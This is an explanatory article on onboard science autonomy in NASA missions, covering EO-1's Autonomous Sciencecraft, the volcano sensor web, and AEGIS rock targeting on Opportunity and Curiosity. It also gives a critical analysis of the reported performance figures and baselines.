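People had presumably requested most of the 67,104 images. ASE scheduled and carried out these observations but did not choose their targets. An onboard classifier could have changed the schedule only in the 1,470 science scenarios, and it detected what it was designed to find in 257 of them, or about 17%. The totals do not show how many of those detections were correct or how many events the classifiers missed. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) had already reported more than 1,500 runs with onboard analysis ten years before the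 mission ended, so the two sources probably counted them differently.

The data figures amount to an overall reduction by a factor of 116, with factors of 115 for volcanoes, 125 for ice and 106 for floods. The amounts of data acquired in the three categories are all exact multiples of 150 megabytes, which suggests that the team multiplied the number of images by a standard size. The reduction is still large, but the report also calls it a more than hundredfold increase in "science return" per unit of data sent down, which treats a summary as worth as much as the full image. A volcanologist may need only a count of hot pixels to know that an eruption has started, but a scientist who later wants to study the surrounding rock needs the rest of the image.

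The report also claims that cloud filtering would double the number of usable images, because cloud covers more than half of the Earth's middle latitudes at any time. This is a calculation rather than a result from EO-1, and it assumes that the satellite can keep taking replacements until one is clear. But a replacement might also be cloudy, and EO-1 had few chances to take one.

How much ASE shortened response times depends on which earlier procedure it is compared with. NASA JPL says ASE cut the reaction to an event from several days to several hours. The 2017 release says the software could retask EO-1 within a few hours, compared with weeks previously. Neither gives an average for a set of events. The seven-hour response at Mount Erebus is a single measured case, and the volcano's polar location helped.

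The $1.6 million for fiscal year 2006 was a budget figure, because the validation report dates from August 2005 and the fiscal year began that October. The mission manager, Dan Mandl, estimated that ASE accounted for about half of the $2 million reduction. The software saved work because people no longer had to write detailed command sequences. It also helped the team produce new schedules within hours when equipment problems disabled two ground stations that normally handled more than half of EO-1's contacts.

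The $113 million projection is much weaker. The team started with about 2,400 paid images a year at $1,000 each, or $2.4 million, and assumed that ASE made the mission's science ten times as valuable. That adds $21.6 million a year, or $108 million over five years. The other $5 million is the saving in operating costs. The team calls a factor of ten conservative because ASE reduced the data more than a hundredfold, but customers would not pay ten times as much for images just because the satellite sent down less data.

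### Requests from the sensor web

For the 5,971 sensor-web images, the first sign of an event came from somewhere other than EO-1. A sensor web is a network in which a detection by one sensor automatically requests an observation by another. The Volcano Sensor Web used other satellites, instruments on the ground and reports from volcanic ash centres. Sherwood and colleagues describe how it worked:

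1. Programs on the ground collected alerts and converted them to a common format.
2. Another ground program, the Science Event Manager, compared the alerts with rules that scientists had written. If an alert matched, the program requested an image.
3. ASPEN, a planner on the ground that shared its core software with CASPER, tried to fit the request into EO-1's schedule.
4. If there was room, the system sent the request to the satellite.
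5. ASE took the image unless something on board prevented it, such as an extra observation that a classifier had already triggered.

The rules could differ for each volcano. Kilauea in Hawaii is often active, so a scientist might require several high-confidence alerts to trigger an image request. At Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, a single low-confidence alert might be enough. In Iceland, the system counted each earthquake as evidence of an eruption, giving less weight to those that were old or far from a volcano, and requested an image when the total passed a threshold set by experts.

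These rules had to filter out most of the alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in the NASA Volcano Sensorweb* (Davies, Chien and colleagues, 2015) includes a table of volcano alerts that total about 168,000 between 2004 and 2015. Over the whole mission, all the sensor webs together produced fewer than 6,000 images.

NASA reports that more than 35% of the images triggered by volcano alerts showed active heat, more than 100 times the rate for routine monitoring by MODIS, an instrument on two other satellites. *Automated Volcano Monitoring Using Multiple Space and Ground Sensors* (Chien, Davies and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar comparison with MODVOLC, a systematic volcano monitoring system. The difference shows that alerts were a good way to choose where to point a camera with a narrow view. But MODIS surveys the whole globe, including places where nobody expects an eruption, so comparing the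 alerts with a fixed schedule of images of the same active volcanoes would be a harder test.

Other sensor webs monitored fires, floods and ice. In August 2003, a flood alert based on satellite data led EO-1 to photograph the Brahmaputra River in India. That October, a fire map made from MODIS data led EO-1 to photograph burned land in southern California, and people used the image to help plan emergency work there. Both images came before CASPER took its first image from orbit, so a sensor web could work without onboard planning.

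### Erta Ale, January 2017

On 21 January 2017, lava began pouring from new fissures at Erta Ale, an Ethiopian volcano with a long-lived lava lake. EO-1 photographed the eruption three days later. Volcanologists had also asked for images, but according to JPL's release, the data were already on the ground by the time the scientists needed them.

The release makes it hard to tell which software was responsible. It says that artificial intelligence on board EO-1 helped capture the eruption and that ASE managed the sensor web. It also says that another satellite "pinged" EO-1, which then began planning the image. This sounds as if the two satellites communicated directly. An earlier image caption, JPL's *NASA Spacecraft Watches as Eruption Reshapes African Volcano* (2017), is clearer. It says that the Volcano Sensor Web scheduled the observation after receiving data from another spacecraft.

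Neither account includes the commands sent to EO-1, so the table below is based on the usual procedure that Davies et al. and Sherwood et al. describe.

| Step | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Another satellite recorded a rapid change in temperature | On that satellite |
| Software turned the detection into an alert | On the ground |
| The Science Event Manager matched the alert to the scientists' rules | On the ground |
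| ASPEN scheduled an EO-1 image | On the ground |
| CASPER fitted the request into the current plan, and SCL sent the commands | On board EO-1 |
| The thermal classifier analysed the new image | On board EO-1 |

Software on the ground, using rules that scientists had written, therefore decided that Erta Ale needed another image. ASE had to carry out the request safely and analyse the result. At Erebus in 2004, by contrast, EO-1's onboard software had found the heat and requested the second image.

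Ashley Davies, ASE's lead scientist, said in the release that the early image "simply wouldn't have happened without the Volcano Sensor Web". Other satellites also recorded the eruption, and NASA published an image that Landsat 8 took on 26 January, two days after EO-1's. The sensor web provided an earlier view, while the eruption was still developing.

ASE was supposed to last six months, according to Steve Chien, who led the experiment, but it ran for more than 12 years. It stopped operating in March 2017, and NASA decommissioned EO-1 that spring.

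## Opportunity: finding and ranking rocks in an image

Scientists gave Earth Observing-1 a list of places to watch, so its software only had to recognise heat, water or ice there. A Mars rover that has just finished a drive has no list of rocks, so its software must find them in a picture before it can choose between them. AEGIS first did this on Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004.

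In September 2008 Opportunity left Victoria crater for Endeavour, a much larger crater about 19 km away. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* that the length of rovers' drives had been increasing faster than their radio links had been improving. The team therefore received less data for each metre driven, and scientists might never examine much of the ground that Opportunity crossed.

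### A smaller version of OASIS

JPL first developed AEGIS as part of OASIS (the Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System), a research system for rovers. OASIS could rank the data on board so that the most valuable went to Earth first. It could also look for targets worth another measurement. When it found one, it sent a "science alert" to a planner, which checked whether the rover had the resources for the measurement and, if so, changed the rover's commands. In tests on research rovers, JPL used CASPER, the planner that flew on EO-1.

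*Onboard Autonomous Rover Science* (Castano, Estlin and colleagues, 2007) reports the first formal demonstration on FIDO, a test rover at JPL, in which the system detected targets during a drive and reacted to them. The paper also describes an end-of-drive mode in which the rover took a partial panorama, picked a target in it and photographed that target with a narrower field of view. AEGIS does much the same on Mars.

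The planner needed too much computing power for Opportunity, so the team left it out. People had to reserve time, power and memory for AEGIS in the uplink plan, even though the software might find nothing to photograph. EO-1's software could drop one observation to make room for another, but AEGIS could use only the slot people had given it.

In *Automated Targeting for the MER Rovers*, Estlin, Castano and colleagues planned to upload the software in spring 2009, but it did not reach Opportunity until December. They wanted it to aim instruments with a very narrow view, such as Mini-TES, an infrared spectrometer that covered a patch about one degree wide or less. Opportunity's Mini-TES no longer worked, so the team used the panoramic camera. They cropped its pictures to a view of about 4 degrees, which imitated a narrower instrument and reduced the data sent to Earth.

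### What the rover's computer allowed

AEGIS shared Opportunity's 20 MHz processor and 128 megabytes of memory with the software that kept the rover safe. The original rock detector had used 64 megabytes, but AEGIS had to use less than 4, even though each source image took up more than 1.

AEGIS was also slow. Bornstein, Estlin and colleagues report in *Using a Multicore Processor for Rover Autonomous Science* (2011) that outlining the rocks in one image often took 10 to 15 minutes on Mars. An adapted version took an average of 2.9 seconds on one core of a newer processor on Earth. The operations team set a time limit for each run so that AEGIS could not delay a relay pass or another observation. If AEGIS reached the limit, it stopped without choosing a target.

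The team did not have the money or time to build a new version of the rover's flight software around AEGIS, so they loaded it into memory before each use, and it disappeared when the computer next shut down. To start it, they reused a command written for software that looked for dust devils (small whirlwinds) in the rover's images. This command had room for 33 parameters, so scientists could rank rocks by only two properties at a time, while earlier versions had allowed any number. AEGIS also reused the dust-devil software's report format, which could hold at most ten target locations.

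### How Rockster outlines a rock

The source image comes from Opportunity's navigation camera, which takes black-and-white pictures 1,024 pixels square and 45 degrees wide. People choose beforehand where the camera will point. An algorithm called Rockster (Rock Segmentation Through Edge Regrouping) then looks for closed outlines in the image:

1. It smooths the image by blending each pixel with its neighbours in a 5-by-5 block, so that fine texture produces fewer false edges.
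2. It measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, both horizontally and vertically.
3. It keeps only the pixels where the change is sharpest and links them into lines. A faint stretch of edge survives only if it connects to a strong one.
4. It cuts these lines at sharp bends and at T-junctions, where the edge of one object runs into the edge of another.
5. It joins loose ends that lie within a set distance of each other.
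6. It "floods" the background. Bornstein's team compare this to pouring water into the image from the sides. The water cannot cross a line, so any area that lines completely enclose stays dry.
7. It removes isolated specks and traces the outline of each dry area.

For example, a row of pixels might cross from dark soil onto a pale rock, with invented brightness values of 60, 60, 62, 110, 150 and 152. To estimate the change at a pixel, the software can take half the difference between the pixels on either side. This gives 1 at the second pixel, 25 at the third, 44 at the fourth and 21 at the fifth. The change is sharpest at the fourth pixel, so Rockster places the edge there.

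Rockster cuts and joins lines because the first set rarely forms usable outlines. The horizon makes a long edge, markings on a rock make short ones, and an outline breaks wherever the rock is about as bright as the soil behind it. If a gap is too wide for Rockster to close, the flood fill enters the outline and Rockster misses the rock.

Brightness edges are useful for finding outcrop, which often lies flush with the soil. A method that used stereo images to look for objects sticking up from the ground would have trouble finding it. But Rockster looks for closed outlines, which small craters and marks in the soil can also have.

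The team usually ran Rockster in a cautious mode that produced fewer false targets but missed more real rocks. This made sense because the instrument would observe only one target, so AEGIS needed one good rock rather than a complete list. People could also restrict the search to part of the image, for example to exclude the rover's arm or tracks.

### Measuring and filtering the candidates

Rockster reduces about a million pixels to at most a few hundred outlines, according to *Memory-Efficient Onboard Rock Segmentation*. AEGIS then measures each one:

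| Property | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Brightness | The average grey level inside the outline, and how the grey levels vary, as a rough guide to texture |
| Size | The number of pixels inside the outline, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it, and the dimensions of the best-fitting ellipse |
| Shape | How elongated the ellipse is, and a ruggedness score based on the perimeter squared divided by the area |
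| Position | Where the centres of the ellipse and the circle lie in the image |

The perimeter squared divided by the area is about 12.6 for a circle and 16 for a square. It rises as an outline becomes more jagged.

AEGIS measures rocks as they appear in the image, which can be misleading. For example, a pale rock in shadow looks dark. On Opportunity, AEGIS had no distance information when it measured size, so a small rock near the wheels could score higher than a boulder farther away.

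AEGIS next removes candidates that the team has told it to ignore. The team can set a limit on one of the properties, such as a minimum size, to exclude specks and distant objects. AEGIS can also work out where the solar panels and main antenna appear in the image and reject any outline that touches them. Without this step, it might choose part of the rover, because the panels and antenna have many sharp edges and closed shapes.

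### How the target profile picks a winner

For each run, scientists send up a target profile that names one or two properties and specifies whether high or low values are better. AEGIS gives every remaining candidate a score:

f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the values of the two properties. Each α is +1 if scientists want a high value of that property and −1 if they want a low one. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second property counts compared with the first. Scientists set β to 0 to use only the first property.

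An earlier conference paper, also titled *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* (Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, 2010), gives the formula the team used on sol 2172 to look for large, dark rocks. The score was the radius of the largest inscribed circle minus 0.5 times the brightness, which is the general formula with α₁ = +1, α₂ = −1 and β = 0.5.

The table below applies this profile and two others to three rocks. The team used all three kinds of profile on Opportunity, but the rocks, the 0-to-100 scale for size and brightness, and the 0.5 in the second profile are invented.

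| Rock | Size | Brightness | Large and dark: size − 0.5 × brightness | Large and light: size + 0.5 × brightness | Dark: −brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale slab | 80 | 90 | 35 | **125** | −90 |
| Dark boulder | 60 | 20 | **50** | 70 | −20 |
| Dark pebble | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | **−5** |

The boulder ranks first under the first profile, the slab under the second and the pebble under the third. The rocks and the software are the same, so the scientists' settings determine which rock ranks first.

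The weight β and the size filter can also change which rock AEGIS chooses. If the scientists ask for large, dark rocks but set β below about 0.29, the slab ranks above the boulder because its extra size outweighs its paleness. If they ask only for dark rocks but set a minimum size of 20, AEGIS discards the pebble and chooses the boulder.

The formula has no minimum score, so if any candidates survive the filters, one of them will rank first, even if none is interesting. AEGIS returns no target only if Rockster finds no outlines, the filters remove them all, or the run stops early.

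### Pointing the camera

AEGIS aims at the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the highest-ranked outline. This point is always inside the outline, whereas the average position of the pixels in a crescent-shaped rock could lie outside it.

A position in a flat image gives a direction but not a distance. AEGIS therefore passes the point to another program already on the rover, Visual Target Tracking, which takes a pair of stereo images and calculates where the rock is. The rover then turns its mast to centre the rock in the panoramic camera's view.

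People prepare the camera's instructions before the run, choosing which colour filters to use and how much to compress the pictures. If the rover can send only a little data that day, they can choose fewer filters and heavier compression.

The first complete run took place on 4 March 2010, sol 2172 of the mission, near Concepción crater. The ground was scattered with ejecta, rock that the impact had thrown out. According to SpaceNews, AEGIS considered more than 50 rocks and selected a tan, layered one about the size of a football. According to NASA's *First Image from a Mars Rover Choosing a Target, False Color*, the panoramic camera photographed it through 13 filters. Estlin and her team judged all ten of the highest-ranked targets to be good matches for the profile.

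### How reliably Rockster found rocks in tests

Two years before the upload, *Performance Comparison of Rock Detection Algorithms for Autonomous Planetary Geology* (Thompson and Castaño, 2007) compared seven ways of finding rocks, including an early version of Rockster. It used pictures from a test yard, computer-generated scenes and images from Opportunity's twin, Spirit. People had marked the rocks by hand, including more than 13,000 in 13 navigation-camera images. The comparison ignored rocks smaller than 4 cm.

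The easiest task was to pick a point that lay on a rock. The detectors that could do this routinely placed 60 to 70% of their points on rocks. The best, Rockfinder, reliably exceeded 90% on the navigation-camera images. Rocks covered between 0 and 40% of the ground in the test images, so Thompson and Castaño concluded that even the worst detector could significantly improve on aiming blindly.

Finding all the rocks was much harder. On average, no detector found more than 60% of them in any set of real photographs, even when a detection counted if just over half of its area lay on the rock. Rockster found the largest share in Spirit's navigation images, but its results varied a lot between images. Most detectors also mistook shadows for rocks.

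Few detections passed a stricter test that required the detected outline to match the rock closely. This is a problem for ranking, because AEGIS calculates size and shape from the outline. If Rockster traces only the sunlit half of a boulder, the camera may still point at it, but the software will underestimate its size. Rockster also did better on small rocks than on large ones in this comparison, and scientists often set Opportunity to look for large ones.

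The team changed and tuned Rockster before sending it to Mars, so these error rates do not apply directly to the version that flew. They tuned it on 246 navigation images from both rovers, covering dunes, craters, outcrop and loose rock. They recorded the results and checked that later versions of the software still produced them. This check could reveal new bugs, but it could not measure accuracy on unfamiliar scenes because the team had tuned the software on the same images.

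They also wrote 348 tests of individual functions and ran AEGIS on a full-size rover in a sandbox at JPL. Some tests cut the available memory or interrupted a run. Their main purpose was to confirm that AEGIS could fail without harming the rover.

### Sixteen runs on Mars

Estlin and colleagues list 16 AEGIS runs up to sol 2550, in March 2011. It could report up to ten targets per run, and the team checked whether each was a rock.

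| Result | Runs | Sols |
|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all of the reported targets were rock | 10 | 2138, 2172, 2221, 2247, 2278, 2290, 2304, 2312, 2313, 2550 |
| Most or all of the reported targets were not rock | 3 | 2204, 2325, 2428 |
| No targets reported, in a scene of mainly soil | 2 | 2332, 2407 |
| Stopped at the time limit | 1 | 2292 |

AEGIS reported 117 targets, of which 97 (83%) were rock. Of the 20 that were not, 19 came from three scenes that contained mainly soil. The software was therefore much better at choosing among rocks than at recognising when none were worth choosing, although it correctly reported no targets in the other two soil scenes.

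Each of those three runs failed for a different reason. On sol 2204, a drive stopped early in an unexpected place, and AEGIS picked out ten features in the rover's wheel tracks. The team counted these as non-rock detections but noted that tracks can be worth photographing, because Opportunity's wheels had sometimes exposed interesting material. On sol 2325, the top target was a cable on the rover's deck that extended slightly beyond the area the software had masked. On sol 2428, the settings allowed very small targets, and AEGIS chose a false target near the horizon. The team later changed the settings to prevent errors like the last two.

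The counts do not include rocks that AEGIS missed. They also overstate how often a run produced a useful picture. On sols 2247 and 2278, the software found rocks, but the camera could not photograph them because an earlier driving error had disabled the mast. At most eight of the 16 runs ended with a picture of a rock AEGIS had chosen.

Most of the successful runs found outcrop or loose rocks. *One Year of AEGIS Onboard Science on the way to Endeavour Crater* lists outcrop, crater ejecta and cobbles among the targets that AEGIS detected and photographed in colour. On sol 2550 AEGIS found several large boulders that interested the scientists. Because the rover already had a colour picture, the team could spend more of the next sol on driving and other work.

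A bad choice did little harm, because AEGIS could only take extra pictures. If it picked a patch of soil, the team received a few unhelpful pictures and lost time and power they might have used for something else. Tara Estlin, who led the work at JPL and drove the rover, told SpaceNews that AEGIS was a way to get "some bonus science".

Opportunity reached the rim of Endeavour in early August 2011, after driving 21.5 km from Victoria, according to SpaceRef. NASA named AEGIS its Software of the Year for 2011.

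## Curiosity: aiming a laser before Earth has seen the scene

On Opportunity, AEGIS could only take extra pictures. On Curiosity, which landed in 2012, JPL used it to aim ChemCam, the laser instrument on the rover's mast. This let AEGIS measure the chemistry of a rock that nobody on Earth had seen, but it required much finer aim. Opportunity's cropped pictures were about 4 degrees wide, while ChemCam's laser measures a spot 0.35 to 0.55 millimetres across.

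In *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, Estlin, Gaines and colleagues describe two planned uses for the AEGIS software. After a drive, AEGIS would find a rock in a navigation image and point the laser at it. When people had already chosen a very small target, AEGIS would correct the aim just before the laser fired, which the team calls pointing refinement.

### What changed in the software

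The team had loaded AEGIS into Opportunity's memory before each use. On Curiosity, they made it a permanent part of the flight software, adding about 21,000 lines of code to the existing 3.8 million, according to JPL. Curiosity's processor runs at 133 MHz, compared with 20 MHz for Opportunity's, and AEGIS may use up to 16 megabytes of memory instead of 4.

Scientists can now rank targets by any number of properties at once, whereas the borrowed command on Opportunity allowed only two. AEGIS also uses stereo images to work out each candidate's distance and actual size, so it can discard rocks beyond ChemCam's 7-metre range and tell a pebble near the wheels from a distant boulder.

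Estlin and colleagues also wanted to include TextureCam, but only if the rover had enough room for it. This program learns from labelled pictures to recognise surfaces by their patterns of light and dark pixels. In their later description, Francis and Estlin mention only Rockster, the edge-based method that AEGIS had used on Opportunity.

The upload was planned for late summer 2014 but happened in October 2015. In the first tests on Mars, AEGIS only processed images and selected targets. Later the team let it act on its choices, ending with a full series of laser pulses. They had to fit the tests around the rover's other work, including a study of sand dunes in January 2016. They finished testing in February, trained the scientists and operators, and released AEGIS for routine use in May.

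### From a navigation image to nine laser points

On 14 July 2016, sol 1400 of the mission, Curiosity drove about 13 metres. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* (2016) shows the navigation image that AEGIS searched afterwards and the rock it selected. Together with the usual procedure in Francis, Estlin and colleagues, in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*, it gives the following sequence:

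1. A few minutes after the drive, the navigation camera took a stereo picture of the new place.
2. AEGIS outlined the possible targets, measured them and discarded any that were unsuitable or unsafe.
3. It ranked the rest. The scientists had set the target profile to favour bright outcrop, because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose.
4. The highest-ranked target was a pale patch of bedrock about 5.6 centimetres across. The rover turned its mast to aim ChemCam at it.
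5. ChemCam photographed the target through its telescope, fired at a grid of nine points and took a second photograph.

The rover finished all of this less than 30 minutes after taking the navigation image. Francis and colleagues report that capturing the image and choosing a target typically takes 4 to 8 minutes, much of it spent on the stereo calculation. JPL's more recent figure is 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, and the time rises almost in proportion to the number of targets AEGIS finds.

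A target of this size allows for large aiming errors. If the rock was 3 metres away and the laser points were 6 millimetres apart, the grid was 12 millimetres wide. The mast's usual error of about 2 milliradians could have moved the grid 6 millimetres off centre, and all nine points would still have landed on the patch.

AEGIS chose the rock because it looked like bright outcrop. Scientists then used the laser data to identify it as probably part of the Stimson unit, a layer of sandstone.

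The operations team decides in advance how many targets ChemCam will measure and how it will measure them. Estlin and colleagues expected to measure the top three to five in a typical run, but only one or two are marked in the published examples from Curiosity. AEGIS cannot add laser points if the first results look unusual. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in space, describes this kind of targeting as a "safe, bounded extension of the science plan".

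### How a 2-milliradian error can miss a vein

Mineral veins are a much harder target than a patch of bedrock. In Curiosity's pictures they range from a few millimetres to several centimetres wide, according to *Semantic segmentation of light-toned veins in multimodal ChemCam data*. The wide ones are easy to hit, but some of the narrow ones are smaller than the mast's usual pointing error.

A grid of laser shots can still miss a narrow target. JPL puts the usual spacing between points at 1 to 2 milliradians, or 3 to 6 millimetres at a distance of 3 metres. If ChemCam aims a 3-by-3 grid at an upright vein 2 millimetres wide at that distance, a column of points hits the vein only if it lands within about a millimetre of the vein's centre.

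| Spacing between columns | Aiming error to the right | Where the columns land, measured from the centre of the vein | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm (1 milliradian) | None | −3, 0 and 3 mm | The middle column hits |
| 3 mm (1 milliradian) | 6 mm (2 milliradians) | 3, 6 and 9 mm | All nine points miss |
| 6 mm (2 milliradians) | 3 mm (1 milliradian) | −3, 3 and 9 mm | All nine points miss |
| 6 mm (2 milliradians) | 6 mm (2 milliradians) | 0, 6 and 12 mm | The left column hits |

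With the closer spacing, a 2-milliradian error moves the whole grid off the vein. With the wider spacing, the grid still covers the vein after the same error, and one column happens to land on it, but a 1-milliradian error puts the vein between two columns. In both cases where the grid misses, it would also narrowly miss a vein 5 millimetres wide, because the nearest column would be 3 millimetres from the vein's centre and the vein would extend only 2.5 millimetres to either side.

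The mast's gears have some play, its parts expand and contract with temperature, and the rover can settle slightly after it stops. People also choose targets in navigation images, where a narrow vein several metres away may be hard to locate. An error of a pixel or two in the commands could make ChemCam miss the vein (Government Executive, 2017), and there may be no second try if the rover is due to drive away.

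Estlin and colleagues report that hitting such a target often took several rounds of commands. The team first had ChemCam photograph the area through its telescope. When the picture reached Earth, they measured how far off the aim was and sent a correction with the next plan. Each correction could add a sol, during which the rover had to stay in place.

### Correcting the aim on the rover

Pointing refinement does the same job within one set of commands. People choose the area and command the observation as usual. AEGIS first takes a picture through ChemCam's telescope with the commanded aim. It searches the picture for the kind of feature scientists have specified, often a bright vein, and calculates a new aim that puts the grid on the highest-ranked one.

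The method works because the laser and camera share a telescope, so the picture shows where ChemCam is actually pointing. The picture is 20 milliradians across, so a vein that misses the centre by 2 milliradians is still well within view. Taking and analysing the picture adds only 90 to 100 seconds to an observation.

According to NASA JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017), AEGIS directed ChemCam 54 times in roughly its first year of routine use, and only two of those runs were for pointing refinement. Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, called this refinement "pointing insurance" for when operators are not confident of hitting a vein on the first try.

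In March 2018, Francis and Estlin wrote that refinement had improved the aim in every run so far and had sometimes kept ChemCam from missing its target altogether. They don't give the number of runs, but if use had continued at about two a year, their claim would rest on very few.

People keep more control in this mode than after a drive, because they have seen the place and chosen where to look. AEGIS can only choose among features in the telescope's narrow view, though it could still pick the wrong vein if that view contained two similar ones.

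The team can also combine the two modes. AEGIS then finds a rock in a navigation image, points the telescope at it, takes a close-up and looks for a small feature on the rock. The laser could then hit a narrow vein that no person had seen.

### How often AEGIS hit the preferred material

JPL reports that over 93% of the targets AEGIS selected in its first year were of the kind the team preferred, compared with about 24% expected from blind targeting. The figures come from an evaluation that Francis and his co-workers published in *Science Robotics* in 2017. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Science in Space*, a critical review, that the rover covered about 2.5 km of unexplored terrain during the evaluation.

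The rate above 93% comes from a small number of runs. If each of the 52 runs that were not for pointing refinement produced one target, at most three choices were bad. With three bad choices, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 84% to 98%.

JPL's summary does not say who compared each target with what the scientists had asked for and decided whether it counted as preferred. The obvious judges were mission members, who also set the target profiles and knew which targets the software had chosen. This may not matter much for most targets, since bedrock and sand are usually easy to tell apart, but it matters more for a half-buried slab or a dust-covered rock.

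The 24% is an expected rate, because ChemCam did not also take blind shots after each AEGIS run. Its exact value depends on how the evaluators estimated where those shots would have landed.

JPL also gives figures for a longer period, sols 1343 to 2830, which is roughly the first four years:

| What counts as a success | AEGIS | Blind targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred material, first year | Over 93% | About 24% |
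| Preferred material, sols 1343 to 2830 | Over 86% | Under 20% |
| Outcrop or other rock, sols 1343 to 2830 | Over 90% | Under 40% |

The longer period includes the first year, so the rate for the later years alone was probably somewhat below 86%. This does not show that the software got worse, because the lower rate is within the range expected from chance variation in the first year. The estimate for blind targeting also fell, which suggests that preferred material was scarcer along the later part of the route.

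The last row helps explain AEGIS's advantage. If we treat the limits in the table as exact values and assume that preferred material is always rock, AEGIS was about 2.3 times as likely as a blind shot to hit rock. When AEGIS hit rock, it hit the preferred kind about 96% of the time, compared with about half the time for a blind shot. Overall, AEGIS was a little over four times as likely to hit preferred material, and finding rock and choosing the right kind contributed about equally to that advantage.

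### A comparison with a scientist would be harder

Blind targeting is a fair baseline for deciding whether to use AEGIS after a drive, because the team had used it with ChemCam before. Francis said in the 2017 release that "half the time it would just hit soil".

The comparison is much weaker evidence of how good the choices are. Suppose a scene contains forty pieces of pale outcrop, one of which has an odd dark band. If the profile is set to pale outcrop, hitting any of the forty counts as a success. A geologist with the same image might choose the banded one. The 93% would be the same whether AEGIS chose that piece or any of the others.

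Wang and colleagues argue that showing a system makes a scientific decision requires an explicit objective, new data that change the choice, and a meaningful baseline. AEGIS clearly has the first two, since scientists specify what they want and the navigation image determines which rock the laser hits. Blind targeting in a fixed direction is a meaningful baseline for testing whether AEGIS makes better use of the afternoon, but not for testing whether it chooses as a scientist would.

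The mission already has most of what it needs for a harder test of AEGIS, since the navigation images come back to Earth. Scientists who don't know what AEGIS picked could each choose one target from an image, within the same range and under the same safety rules. Other scientists could then judge all the choices without knowing who or what made them. Having several people choose for each image would help, because geologists may disagree with one another as often as they disagree with the software.

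A very simple program, such as one that aims at the brightest patch within 7 metres, would also be a useful comparison. If it hit outcrop 85% of the time, the outlines and the ranking would be adding very little, but if it managed only 40%, they would clearly be worth the computing.

Blind shots sample the ground without regard to how it looks, so they give a less biased idea of what the rover is driving over. AEGIS targets chosen for their brightness overrepresent bright rock by design, so anyone who uses them to estimate an area's average composition has to allow for that.

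### How much more data ChemCam collected

Two sources give slightly different figures for how much ChemCam's output rose after AEGIS arrived:

- *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023), citing the 2017 evaluation, gives a rise from 256 to 327 "collections per sol", or 28%.
- JPL's project page, citing a 2023 paper by Verma, gives a rise from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol, or 22%. The same page rounds this to 25%.

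The 256 "collections" per sol must be single laser shots, averaged over all sols, including those on which ChemCam did nothing. A rover could not make 256 complete observations in a sol, and an older count of shots gives a similar rate. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own*, ChemCam had fired more than 350,000 shots at about 10,000 points on more than 1,400 targets by July 2016. The mission was then about 1,400 sols old, so the average was about 250 shots per sol.

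The two starting values differ by only one shot, so most of the disagreement is in the rate after AEGIS. The 2017 evaluation could cover only about the first year, while the 2023 paper could average over a longer period. This probably explains the difference, although neither source gives the dates for its averages.

ChemCam normally fires 30 shots at each point, according to the method in *Origin and composition of three heterolithic boulder- and cobble-bearing deposits*, so a nine-point grid takes 270. Between 56 and 71 more shots per sol is therefore about one extra grid every four or five sols.

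AEGIS alone could account for most of that rise. Francis and Estlin counted more than 130 AEGIS targets by March 2018, roughly 650 sols after routine use began. At 270 shots per target, AEGIS would have added about 54 shots per sol, which is close to the rise in JPL's figure and about three-quarters of the rise in the other figure. The net gain was probably smaller, because the average from before May 2016 already included some blind shots.

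Other changes on the rover also affected the average, so a comparison of the years before and after AEGIS includes their effects. In early 2017 Curiosity's drill was malfunctioning, and the team had stopped using it to take samples. Lakdawalla (2017), in *Curiosity update, sols 1600-1674*, notes that the team kept the rover's other instruments busy in the meantime, including ChemCam. But ChemCam itself was out of action for part of that winter and did not return to normal laser work until sol 1605.

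By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity, according to JPL. That is about one every six sols over ten years, only slightly slower than in the first two years. JPL adds that when the mission's leaders applied for more funding, they named AEGIS as a key reason for the rover's higher productivity.

### The finds on sols 1612 and 1662

AEGIS cannot choose targets by the elements they contain, because their chemistry is unknown until the laser has fired. People found in the data that two of its targets were chemically unusual.

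The first was on sol 1612, in February 2017, when Curiosity was at the edge of the Bagnold Dunes. Lakdawalla reprints the mission posts from those days. The team did not have time for both a long drive and work with the rover's arm before the last relay pass that could inform the next plan. They chose to drive towards a ridge about 30 metres ahead, where earlier images showed plenty of bedrock. They also expected less data than usual, so they planned fewer pictures of the new place.

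After the drive, AEGIS selected a target in which ChemCam measured the highest chlorine concentration it had found up to then. Chlorine interests Mars scientists because it occurs in salts, which can be left behind when water evaporates.

The plan already covered sol 1613, so people could not respond until sol 1614. Herkenhoff writes in *Sols 1614-1616* that they decided ChemCam would measure three bedrock targets, Columbia Falls, Spider Lake and Loon Stream. An X-ray instrument on the arm would then measure several overlapping spots around Spider Lake to see whether the composition varied. On sol 1616 the rover would drive on towards the dunes.

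JPL says the chlorine find prompted follow-up work, and according to the 2017 release, it helped direct the next day's planning. The weekend plan fits that account, since the team scheduled three more ChemCam observations and a detailed arm measurement of the bedrock at the same stop. But Herkenhoff mentions neither chlorine nor AEGIS in the post about the plan, and the team might have studied a good block of bedrock there anyway. Herkenhoff does report that colour pictures arrived during planning and helped the team choose where to place the arm.

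The second find came on sol 1662, when Curiosity had just finished its work in the dunes and was heading for Vera Rubin Ridge. An AEGIS target contained unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron, and JPL again reports that the science team followed it up. On sol 1666 the team pointed ChemCam and a colour camera at two places on a wind-worn outcrop to check whether changes in colour meant changes in composition. Lakdawalla does not connect that observation with the AEGIS result.

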